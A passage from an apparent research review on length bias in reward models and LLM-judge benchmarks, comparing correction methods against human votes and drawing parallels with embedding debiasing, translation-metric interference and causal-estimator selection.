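RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Huang and colleagues' best variant, which subtracts a length penalty and then applies the calibration, raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. It lowered the scores of four of the models, by about a point at most.

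The same variant did less well on AlpacaEval, where Huang and colleagues measured how much the scores changed when a prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. With plain calibration, the relative spread was 9–12% across the eight reward models. With the extra penalty, it was higher for seven of them, reaching 25.6% for one. They attribute the difference to larger gaps in length between AlpacaEval answers, which increase the penalty's effect, so a penalty that helps on one test set can be too strong for another. Fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with 60% in RewardBench.

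FiMi-RM's accuracy on human preferences shows the same trade-off in the preprint as in the published version. Accuracy fell from 80.05% to 71.22% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 58.72% to 67.39% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer more often in this dataset (58% of pairs against 40%), so overall accuracy fell from 70.83% to 69.00%.

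Giving both groups equal weight removes the advantage of guessing the longer answer. With this weighting, accuracy in the preprint barely changed for the 7-billion-parameter model (69.4% to 69.3%) and fell for the smaller one (69.3% to 68.5%). In the published version, it rose from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma. Only the Gemma result suggests that the correction made the reward model noticeably better at telling good answers from bad. In the other cases, it mainly reduced errors in one group while adding them in the other.

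In 2025, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argued that earlier corrections had lowered reward-model accuracy by ignoring the legitimate influence of length, and proposed adjusting for length differently depending on the question. Fein and colleagues cite 2025 work that found existing techniques often "overcorrect" and perform poorly in later use. The fall reported in the preprint is consistent with this criticism, but it would also occur if the human labels were biased towards length.

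Kim and colleagues used a more one-sided test, taking from Chatbot Arena votes only pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Their ordinary reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs, and the corrected one on 49.3%. The correction therefore removed a strong preference for length, but random guessing would score 50% on this test, and always picking the shorter answer would score 100%.

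The same reward models scored close to chance on RewardBench (48.6% before correction and 50.6% after). On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, Kim and colleagues report averages of 0.250 before and 0.276 after, but the five category scores they list for the uncorrected model average 0.293, which would put it ahead of every corrected model. A reward model this weak seems unlikely to have trained the assistant to write better answers. It may score the assistant's own answers more accurately than it scores benchmark pairs, but until someone shows that, the rise in the raw win rate needs replication.

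Cai and colleagues designed a fairer test. In their original data, the longer answer was preferred in 59.8% of pairs, and ordinary reward models were only 56–64% accurate. Those models relied very little on the prompts, since replacing each prompt with the words "empty prompt" left accuracy about the same and more than 88% of the verdicts unchanged.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite every pair twice, once to make the preferred answer shorter and once to make it longer. Always choosing the longer answer scores 50% on this set, as does always choosing the shorter one, so the test penalises overcorrection as much as the original bias. Most ordinary reward models scored below 60%. Cai and colleagues report that their corrected reward model did best across model families and sizes, ahead of *ODIN*. The test still relies on GPT-4o to change an answer's length without changing which answer is better,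 and Kim and colleagues rely on GPT-4o-mini in much the same way. But GPT-4o's errors wouldn't consistently favour methods that shorten answers.

### Questions with fixed answers

Huang and colleagues also ran their DPO models on eight standard benchmarks, including school maths (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). These have correct answers or rules that a program can check, so a judge's preference for longer answers doesn't affect the score. The table gives the average over all eight.

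| Model and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected reward | Length penalty | Post-hoc calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

DPO lowered the average in every case, and calibration recovered between a third and two-thirds of that drop. This is the best evidence in the paper that the correction did more than raise a length-controlled score. It doesn't favour calibration over a simple penalty, though, because the two are within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four rows.

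These benchmarks also don't measure the harm that a length correction is most likely to cause. A model that has stopped explaining its travel recommendations can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The results show that the correction limited the damage to knowledge and reasoning, but not whether the open-ended answers became more useful.

Zhao and colleagues used IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer followed instructions such as a required format. FiMi-RM raised DPO's accuracy from 17.4% to 19.0% with Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% with Gemma. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so each gain is roughly nine more correct answers. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores answers with no length correction, the average rose from 4.44 to 4.82 with Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 with Gemma. These models wrote shorter answers on AlpacaEval, so the MT-Bench gains probably didn't come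 from extra length.

### Where the raw win rate rose

The table compares training with each correction to the same training without it. It also includes the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a length penalty raised the corrected score and lowered the raw one.

| Method and setting | Answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Raw rate up, length down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
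| Length-regularised DPO, dialogue | Shorter | Slightly up, not significant | Not used | Not established |
| Length-regularised DPO, summaries | Shorter | Slightly down, not significant | Not used | No |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty (Liu and colleagues) | Shorter | 57.6% → 50.3% | 45.5% → 50.5% | No |
| Post-hoc calibration, four settings | Shorter | Not reported | Up 7 to 9.5 points | Unknown |
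| FiMi-RM, four published settings | Shorter | Up 1.8 to 5.6 points | Up 2.1 to 4.3 points | Yes |
| FiMi-RM, preprint, DPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shorter | 79.7% → 79.4% | 73.7% → 73.8% | No |
| *ODIN*, as tested by Zhao and colleagues | Shorter | Up in three of four settings | Up in all four | In three of four |
| *ODIN*, as tested by Kim and colleagues | Shorter | 28.5% → 11.3% | 19.0% → 12.2% | No |
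| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Shorter | 28.5% → 32.6% | 19.0% → 37.2% | Yes |
| Response-conditioned DPO (Cai and colleagues) | Shorter than other baselines | Highest "quality win ratio" | Not stated | Yes, if the ratio is uncorrected |

FiMi-RM has the best support, because its raw gain recurs across two models and two ways of using the reward, and comes with small gains on a test scored by a program. With rewritten pairs, length falls more and the raw gain is clear, but the reward model barely beats chance. Huang and colleagues could settle the question for post-hoc calibration just by publishing the raw win rate, which AlpacaEval produces from the same verdicts as the length-controlled one.

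## Do length-corrected scores agree with human judgement?

Human votes are the obvious check on a corrected score, and Hu and colleagues collected some on the same kind of comparison that AlpacaEval scores. They think longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so they wanted a metric that compares answers of similar length instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under three prompts. One asked for concise answers limited to the most crucial points, another for detailed answers covering everything relevant, and the third, "quality enhancement", for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They compared each set with the same model's ordinary answers, AlpacaEval's usual baseline. The raters were 25 researchers and professionals from the tech industry with expertise in language models.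 The researchers divided the 805 comparisons into eight parts, gave each part to five randomly chosen raters, and randomised which answer appeared on the left.

| Prompt | Human win rate | Raw win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 15.96% | 35.16% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 65.83% | 54.13% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.70% | 70.16% | 49.37% |

The raw win rate is within about five points of the human votes in every row, while the length-controlled rate differs from them by 7 to 24 points. Switching from the concise prompt to the quality-enhancement prompt raised the win rate by 56 points with human raters, 54 with GPT-4 and 14 after length control. So these raters responded to the prompts about as strongly as GPT-4 did. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

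The table doesn't establish that, though, because the length-controlled score is about answers of equal length, while the raters saw answers of different lengths. If people prefer longer answers, even a perfect length-controlled score should be higher than the human rate for concise answers and lower for long ones, which is the pattern in the table.

### Human votes at matched length

A fairer test needs human votes on answers of similar length, which the study also includes. For their own metric, AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of reference answers, covering 0–200 words, 200–400 words, and so on up to 1,000. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with the reference in the same length range, such as 400–600 words for a 450-word answer. People also judged these matched pairs for GPT-4 Turbo and two open models. The last two columns show how far each AlpacaEval score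 is from the human win rate on these matched pairs.

| Model and prompt | Human win rate, matched length | Length-controlled win rate | Length-controlled minus human | Raw minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 29.56% | 35.16% | +5.6 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 56.02% | 54.13% | −1.9 | +9.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality enhancement | 58.88% | 49.37% | −9.5 | +11.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 7.24% | 25.73% | +18.5 | +3.9 |
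| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 41.99% | 38.62% | −3.4 | +8.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, quality enhancement | 51.63% | 42.59% | −9.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 8.56% | 31.03% | +22.5 | +4.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 39.97% | 38.50% | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, quality enhancement | 43.18% | 40.62% | −2.6 | +5.7 |

The defence of the length-controlled score mostly holds for GPT-4 Turbo. The score's errors are much smaller when raters see answers of similar length, and it is closer than the raw score to human judgement in all three rows. On detailed answers, it is closer for every model.

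Matching the lengths hardly changed how often people preferred the concise answers from Llama (5.7% before, 7.2% after) and Qwen (9.2% before, 8.6% after), so the length-controlled score is about 18 points too high for Llama and 22 for Qwen. Across the table, the score is too high for every set of concise answers and too low for every set of longer ones. Errors in that direction would benefit a model trained to be brief.

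The score also got one ordering wrong. With GPT-4 Turbo, the detailed answers scored nearly five points higher than the quality-enhancement ones, but the quality-enhancement answers had the higher human win rate with or without matching. Both sets of answers came from the same model and differed only in the prompt used, which is close to the comparison that papers on length penalties need to make.

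Some of the error on concise answers may come from the matching. The ranges are 200 words wide, and the references in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 40-word answer would still be much shorter than its matched reference. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 30% of the time against references by the same model, so differences in length or content probably remained.

Matching also measures something slightly different, because it compares both answers at the tested model's length, while length control estimates how they would compare at the baseline's length. AlpacaEval's regression treats the two as equivalent because its length term is zero whenever the lengths are equal. But a model could be much worse than GPT-4 at short answers and only somewhat worse at long ones. Llama's ordinary answers had a raw win rate of 34.3% and Qwen's 28.3%, so 25.7% and 31.0% may be reasonable estimates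 of how these models would do if they wrote more. Someone reading the concise answers would still prefer GPT-4's more than 90% of the time.

The human figures need replication too. GPT-4's verdicts on the matched pairs differed from the human votes by only 0.7 to 1.2 points in all nine cases, which is surprisingly close. If GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on a fifth of the 805 comparisons, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. About three of the nine gaps should then have exceeded 1.6 points by chance alone.

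The reference answers also give a real example of the extrapolation problem in AlpacaEval's regression. When GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 708 words, they won 71.2% of raw comparisons and 54.3% after length control. At 913 words, the raw rate was 67.0% and the length-controlled rate was 36.2%. The correction subtracted 17 points in the first case and 31 in the second, even though its tanh curve is nearly flat for large differences in length. The baseline's answers average 364 words, so nearly all of these answers were longer, which probably explains the larger correction.

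AdapAlpaca avoids that regression, and Hu and colleagues used it to estimate how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. DPO made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 80 words longer and raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. At matched lengths, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the gain therefore remains when lengths are matched, but GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, so these results don't show that human readers would agree with its judgements.

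### Correlation with a leaderboard

The main evidence for length control is its 0.98 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models. A correlation that high still leaves room for many errors between similar models. Spearman's formula uses the difference $d$ between each model's ranks on the two lists:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a metric ranked 38 models correctly except that it swapped 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and so on down the list, it would get all 19 of those pairs wrong and still have a correlation of 0.996 with the correct ranking. At a correlation of 0.98, a typical model is about two places from its correct rank.

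Individual models can move much further than that. In the French arena data that *What Wins a Vote?* analysed, ratings before and after a correction for formatting had a Pearson correlation of 0.985, but Mistral Large still fell from 3rd to 24th of 116 models.

Automatic evaluation also gets less reliable as models get closer in rating. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) restricted the comparison with Arena to pairs of models with similar ratings, and almost every automatic benchmark performed much worse. With AlpacaEval's instructions and GPT-4o as the judge, performance fell by 25 points for pairs about 40 Arena points apart. A model with a 40-point Arena lead wins about 56% of the time. The five-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported from their length penalty equals about 35 Arena points.

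A length penalty can produce two models of nearly equal quality whose answers differ greatly in length, which makes them especially hard to compare using length-corrected scores. An error in the correction can then determine which model scores higher, even if the same error would barely change the rankings on a leaderboard of more varied models.

*AudioJudge* (2025) found this combination of high correlation and length bias in judges of spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as tied, every judge model tended to prefer the longer one, yet GPT-4o-Audio still reached a correlation above 0.9. According to the paper, the correlation stayed high because the bias mattered mostly in close comparisons, which were about a fifth of the data, and because it didn't favour particular models. A length penalty makes one model's answers consistently shorter, so the second reason no longer holds.

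The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a rival benchmark, reports a correlation of only 0.82 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena across nine models.

### Arena votes as the standard

Even a perfect correlation would show only that a metric agrees with Arena's voters, and those voters prefer longer answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a model of user preferences to about 115,000 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model score every answer for factual accuracy so that they could estimate the effect of length with accuracy held fixed. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60% of the time, while an answer with a perfect accuracy score beat one scoring 7 out of 10 only 57% of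 the time.

That 60% doesn't measure bias, because an accurate answer can still leave out something useful. But voters can also prefer longer answers that aren't better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences over clinical answers with safety criteria and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on those criteria.

Arena's style-controlled ranking also uses a regression to remove the effect of length, so agreement between it and length-corrected scores can be circular, as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Raw votes are a poor standard for anyone who thinks voters overvalue length, and so are style-controlled votes for anyone unsure how much of the length effect to remove.

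*What Wins a Vote?* compared the French arena's rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven, though every confidence interval for the change included zero. Correcting for length and language as well gave a lower correlation than the raw ranking on six of the seven. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with the formatting correction and 0.635 with all three corrections.

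This doesn't prove that the corrections made the rankings worse. Capability benchmarks don't measure how useful an answer is to a reader, and the Epoch comparison omits some of the models that moved most. Two of these are GPT-5.3, which style control moved from 47th to 1st on the arena's live leaderboard, and Mistral Medium, which it moved from 2nd to 28th. Both changes look plausible to someone who already expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model. *What Wins a Vote?* treats this plausibility as weak evidence and recommends publishing raw and corrected rankings side by side.

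### What readers want from length

How much people value extra length depends on how long the answers already are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had rated 29,347 chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation. But the answers came from 2023 models and had a median of 57 words, so the longer ones often had room to add something useful.

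The French arena's answers are much longer, with a median of 691 tokens. *What Wins a Vote?* found that an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning for answers below that median and 6% higher odds for answers above it. This resembles the flattening curve that Zhao and colleagues found in reward models, a shape that a fixed penalty per token can't match.

The effect of length also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Fradkin and colleagues summarised prompts in the Arena data with three numerical scores, and found that raising one of these by a standard deviation increased the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 66%.

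People also differ in how much they like longer answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter ones. By their figures, someone whose taste for length is one standard deviation above average would choose the longer answer 67% of the time, while someone one standard deviation below average would choose it 52% of the time. They note that part of this spread may come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point and 24% asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when rating other conversations.

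*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports much larger differences between users, but noise probably explains many of them. The paper ranks models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compares these rankings with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings were calculated with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Both methods used the same votes, so this gap comes from the calculation and not from the users. The users submitted about 59 queries each on average, which is too few to rank 20 models reliably, even for someone who agrees with the majority.

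People don't always like the answers that help them most. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to scan longer answers rather than read them in full, but said they valued how comprehensive they were. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. This second study was observational, and a tutor may write more when a student is already struggling.

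Shorter answers have drawbacks too. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to be concise and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers. A small language model judged the concise answers more expert only 26% of the time and more helpful 23% of the time, though its own length bias may account for some of this.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured the loss more directly by counting how many decision-critical items models included in their answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a note that the user liked short answers, its median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. The share of optional items fell further, from 45% to 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer fell from 530 words to 152, but its share of critical items fell only from 96% to 89%. A user who asked for brevity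 might well be happy with either model's short answer, because they couldn't tell from reading it that a critical item was missing.

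## Where else has a fix been graded by its own assumption?

Few papers on length correction include a test that doesn't depend on the correction, so there is little direct evidence of how much a shared assumption inflates the results. In work on word embeddings, machine translation and treatment effects, people had also judged methods with the same definition, metric or model used to build them, but researchers in each field have since run independent tests of their own methods.

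### Gender in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. An algorithm learns the vectors from text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. One embedding trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

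In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this bias. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and a word's bias is its projection on that direction:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Their method, Hard-Debiased, estimates a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and removes the component along that direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". GN-GloVe, a 2018 method, trains the embedding from scratch. It pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector and keeps the rest perpendicular to the gender direction. Users then drop the last coordinate, much as *ODIN* discards its length head. Both methods greatly reduced the projection on the gender direction without hurting performance on standard word-similarity tests.

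Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the debiased vectors by other means. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original embedding and used a clustering algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Chance accuracy is 50% on both tests. They also checked whether words with a male bias in the original embedding still had mostly male-biased neighbours.

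| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | Hard-Debiased: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe: debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Between 71% and 96% of the above-chance accuracy remained after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg explain that most pairs of words stay about as similar as before, because the methods mainly change how words relate to the gender direction. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

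These tests partly depend on the old definition, because the gender labels come from the projection in the original embedding. They would also miss a stereotype that never showed up along that direction. Some of the remaining information may also be ordinary meaning. The most female-biased words included "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate these by topic, and an embedding would be worse if it didn't place "breastfeeding" near "mums". As with length, it is hard to decide how much of the association is bias. First names avoid some of this difficulty, and in both debiased embeddings female names were still closer to family words and male names to career words.

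### Linear and nonlinear removal

Later methods for removing a concept from vectors come with clearer guarantees. LEACE (2023) makes the average vector the same for both groups while changing the vectors as little as possible, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes one common test uninformative. A linear classifier fitted to the data LEACE used will score exactly at chance by construction, and that score is no evidence about new data, nonlinear classifiers or subgroups.

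Their medical example uses vectors computed from chest X-rays. A hospital wants to share the vectors so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the vectors was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure seemed to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube.

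A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and the erased vectors give these average scores:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The average for tube patients is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2. For the others it is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.2. The two groups have the same average, but within each diagnosis the tube patients score 0.6 lower.

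The same table describes a length correction if "tube" becomes "long" and "collapsed lung" becomes "complete". Long answers are more often complete, so to remove the overall correlation between reward and length, the correction scores a long answer 0.6 lower than an equally complete short one. This reward model would pass a check on the overall correlation, even though it penalises length among equally good answers. He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable for linear signals. When the two traits are associated, no erasure can make the groups equal both overall and within each diagnosis without also destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

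Nonlinear methods remove more than linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brought gender classifiers on GloVe vectors close to chance accuracy in some configurations, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether a concept is gone or just harder to find. They prove a stronger guarantee for their own method under ideal conditions, including that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. For the same guarantee to apply to removing length, quality would have to be independent of length.

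### Metrics that choose translations

Machine translation researchers also rely on automatic metrics in place of human raters. Older metrics such as chrF and BLEU count how many character sequences or words a translation shares with a reference translation. Newer ones such as COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Developers use these metrics to build their systems too, for example to pick training data or choose among candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it *metric interference* when developers then evaluate the finished system with the same metric or a related one.

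They studied a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. A 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, writes 20 candidate translations of a sentence. The chosen metric compares each candidate with the others, as if they were references, and the system outputs the one with the best average. The alternative, greedy decoding, writes a single translation by taking the most probable token at each step. These are the results for English to Chinese:

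| Metric that chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to earlier research on how COMET relates to human preferences, a gain that large would ordinarily mean people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.48 points and BLEU by 4.25.

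That fall doesn't show that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-matching metrics may be biased against translations selected with COMET. As a baseline for how the two kinds of metric normally move together, they used the improvement from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of those translations. When translations were selected with COMET, that figure fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET improved but chrF didn't. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 points on COMET.

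A similar distortion appeared at WMT24, an annual translation competition. A Tower-v2 system that used COMET in this way came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human raters.

Evaluating with a different metric from the one used in development, a common precaution, doesn't help much if the two metrics have similar errors, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. COMET and BLEURT have similar training data and architectures, and their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. Selecting translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. Selecting with COMET improved scores on two other neural metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, so they would have seemed to confirm the gain if a paper had reported them as independent checks.

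LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose Chinese-to-English translations, the score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their score on COMET, a separate translation metric, fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Interference was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected by different metrics from a pool of 10 million. Each model did best on the metric used to select its data, or on a close relative of that metric. However, data selected by CometKiwi, one of these metrics, beat a random sample on every metric, with chrF rising from 24.36 to 26.57. The results therefore showed that filtering helped, even though interference made it hard to tell which filter was best. This may be the closer comparison for a length penalty, which also works through training, although preference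 training optimizes its reward much harder than a one-off choice of data does.

### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues also built MINTADJUST, a correction for the interfering metric. They fit a random forest regression, which averages many decision trees, on translations from a system that the metric did not influence. The regression predicts each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. For the system that used COMET, they replace the COMET score with this prediction. If a translation's other scores usually go with a COMET score of 86, it gets 86, even if COMET gave it 89.

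They tested the result against human ratings at WMT24. A metric scores 1 when it ranks pairs of systems as people do, with the same statistical confidence. The right-hand column covers only comparisons between Tower-v2 and other strong systems.

| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
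| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to xCOMET or MetricX would have been slightly worse than keeping COMET, despite the interference. MINTADJUST made almost no difference over all systems and a small difference among the strong systems. Another version, fitted on more systems with only reference-based metrics, reached 0.8656 over all systems. It was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

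The method assumes that COMET's normal relationship to the other metrics would also hold for the new system without interference. Another weakness is that the related metrics it uses as inputs are distorted too. Pombal and colleagues expect these distortions to be smaller than COMET's own and to dilute one another when there are many metrics. Users must also know which metric interfered and have translations from a system it didn't influence. However, the regression was fitted without the human ratings, so the improvement, though modest, isn't circular.

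### Treatment effects that nobody can observe

Suppose a doctor wants to know how much a drug would lower a particular patient's blood pressure. The patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes. Statisticians have many methods for estimating the effect from data on other patients, but they can't check an estimate against the true effect. They therefore need a substitute for it to choose between methods.

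One substitute is a *plug-in criterion*, where the researcher fits another estimator to held-out data, treats its estimates as the truth, and picks the candidate whose estimates are closest to them. Curth and van der Schaar (2023, *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*) suspected that this would favour candidates built like the plug-in estimator, a problem they call *congeniality bias*.

A *pseudo-outcome criterion* instead turns each patient's actual outcome into a noisy target that is right on average. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, the simplest version doubles the outcome of each treated patient and multiplies the outcome of each untreated patient by −2. If everyone would score 10 with the drug and 7 without it, half the targets are 20 and half are −14, so their average is 3, the true effect. Better versions also use fitted models to reduce the noise and allow for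 treatment that isn't random. Errors in those models can still affect the targets, but each target includes an observed outcome.

Curth and van der Schaar simulated outcomes for real patient data so that they would know the true effects. They compared ten candidates, which combined five estimation strategies with either linear regression or boosted decision trees, and recorded which candidate each criterion selected when it didn't select the best one. Plug-in criteria often selected candidates that used the same strategy as the criterion. This bias was strongest for the S-learner, which fits one regression with treatment as an ordinary input, and for an extended version of it. Pseudo-outcome criteria showed much less of this bias. Almost all the criteria also tended to select candidates that matched them in using linear regression or trees, but the linear pseudo-outcome criteria more often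 selected tree-based candidates.

Results in the paper's appendix give an idea of how much accuracy is lost. The table below is for a benchmark with 3,000 records in which the treatment effect varies a lot between patients. The middle column gives each estimator's error relative to that of a boosted T-learner, which fits separate models for treated and untreated patients. The right-hand column gives the error of the model chosen by the matching plug-in criterion, relative to that of the model chosen for how well it predicts observed outcomes. The two baselines have about the same error on this benchmark.

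| Method | Error of the estimator itself | Error of the plug-in criterion's choice |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner, linear | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| T-learner, linear | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| S-learner, boosted trees | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| T-learner, boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Each plug-in criterion selected estimators about as inaccurate as its own plug-in. The linear S-learner criterion must have selected the linear S-learner nearly every time, because no other candidate had an error above 1.93. That method can only learn a single effect shared by all patients, and the criterion favored it because both relied on the same false assumption. The pseudo-outcome criteria selected estimators with errors between 0.98 and 1.08, even when their own models were linear.

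The ranking reverses on a benchmark where the effect is the same for everyone. With 3,000 records, the linear S-learner criterion did better than any other, with an error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the best possible choice. The pseudo-outcome criteria had errors between 4.2 and 4.9. These are averages over only ten simulated datasets, so one or two could have a large influence, but it makes sense that sharing an assumption helped when the assumption was true. A researcher who didn't know how much the effect varied couldn't have told which criterion to trust.

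Better-fitted models reduce the problem, because a plug-in estimate that is close to the truth has little error to share with the estimators it is used to grade. *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) compared 34 criteria on 78 datasets, with 415 candidate estimators for each, and tuned the criteria's own models automatically. With this tuning, plug-in criteria based on the T-learner were competitive with all the others.

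But someone still has to choose the plug-in. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unveiling the Potential of Robustness in Selecting Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimators* that this can lead back to the original problem of choosing an estimator. They add that generating artificial data with known effects doesn't fully solve this, because estimators that resemble the model that generated the data may have an advantage.

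Sharing fitted numbers can also cause errors, even without a false assumption. *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo and Gao, 2026) presents a test that returns a set of estimators meant to contain the best one with a stated probability. In a simulation, the test wrongly excluded the best estimator too often when the same data were used both to fit its supporting models and to choose which comparisons to weight most. Splitting the data to separate the two steps brought the error rate back within the intended limit.

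### Synthetic patients

A more extreme case comes from medical and financial data in which one outcome is rare. Researchers often add synthetic examples of the rare class before training a classifier. They usually check a synthetic patient by finding the most similar real patient and seeing whether that patient belongs to the rare class. But many methods create a synthetic patient by blending two real patients from the rare class, and those two are still in the comparison data, so the closest match is often one of them.

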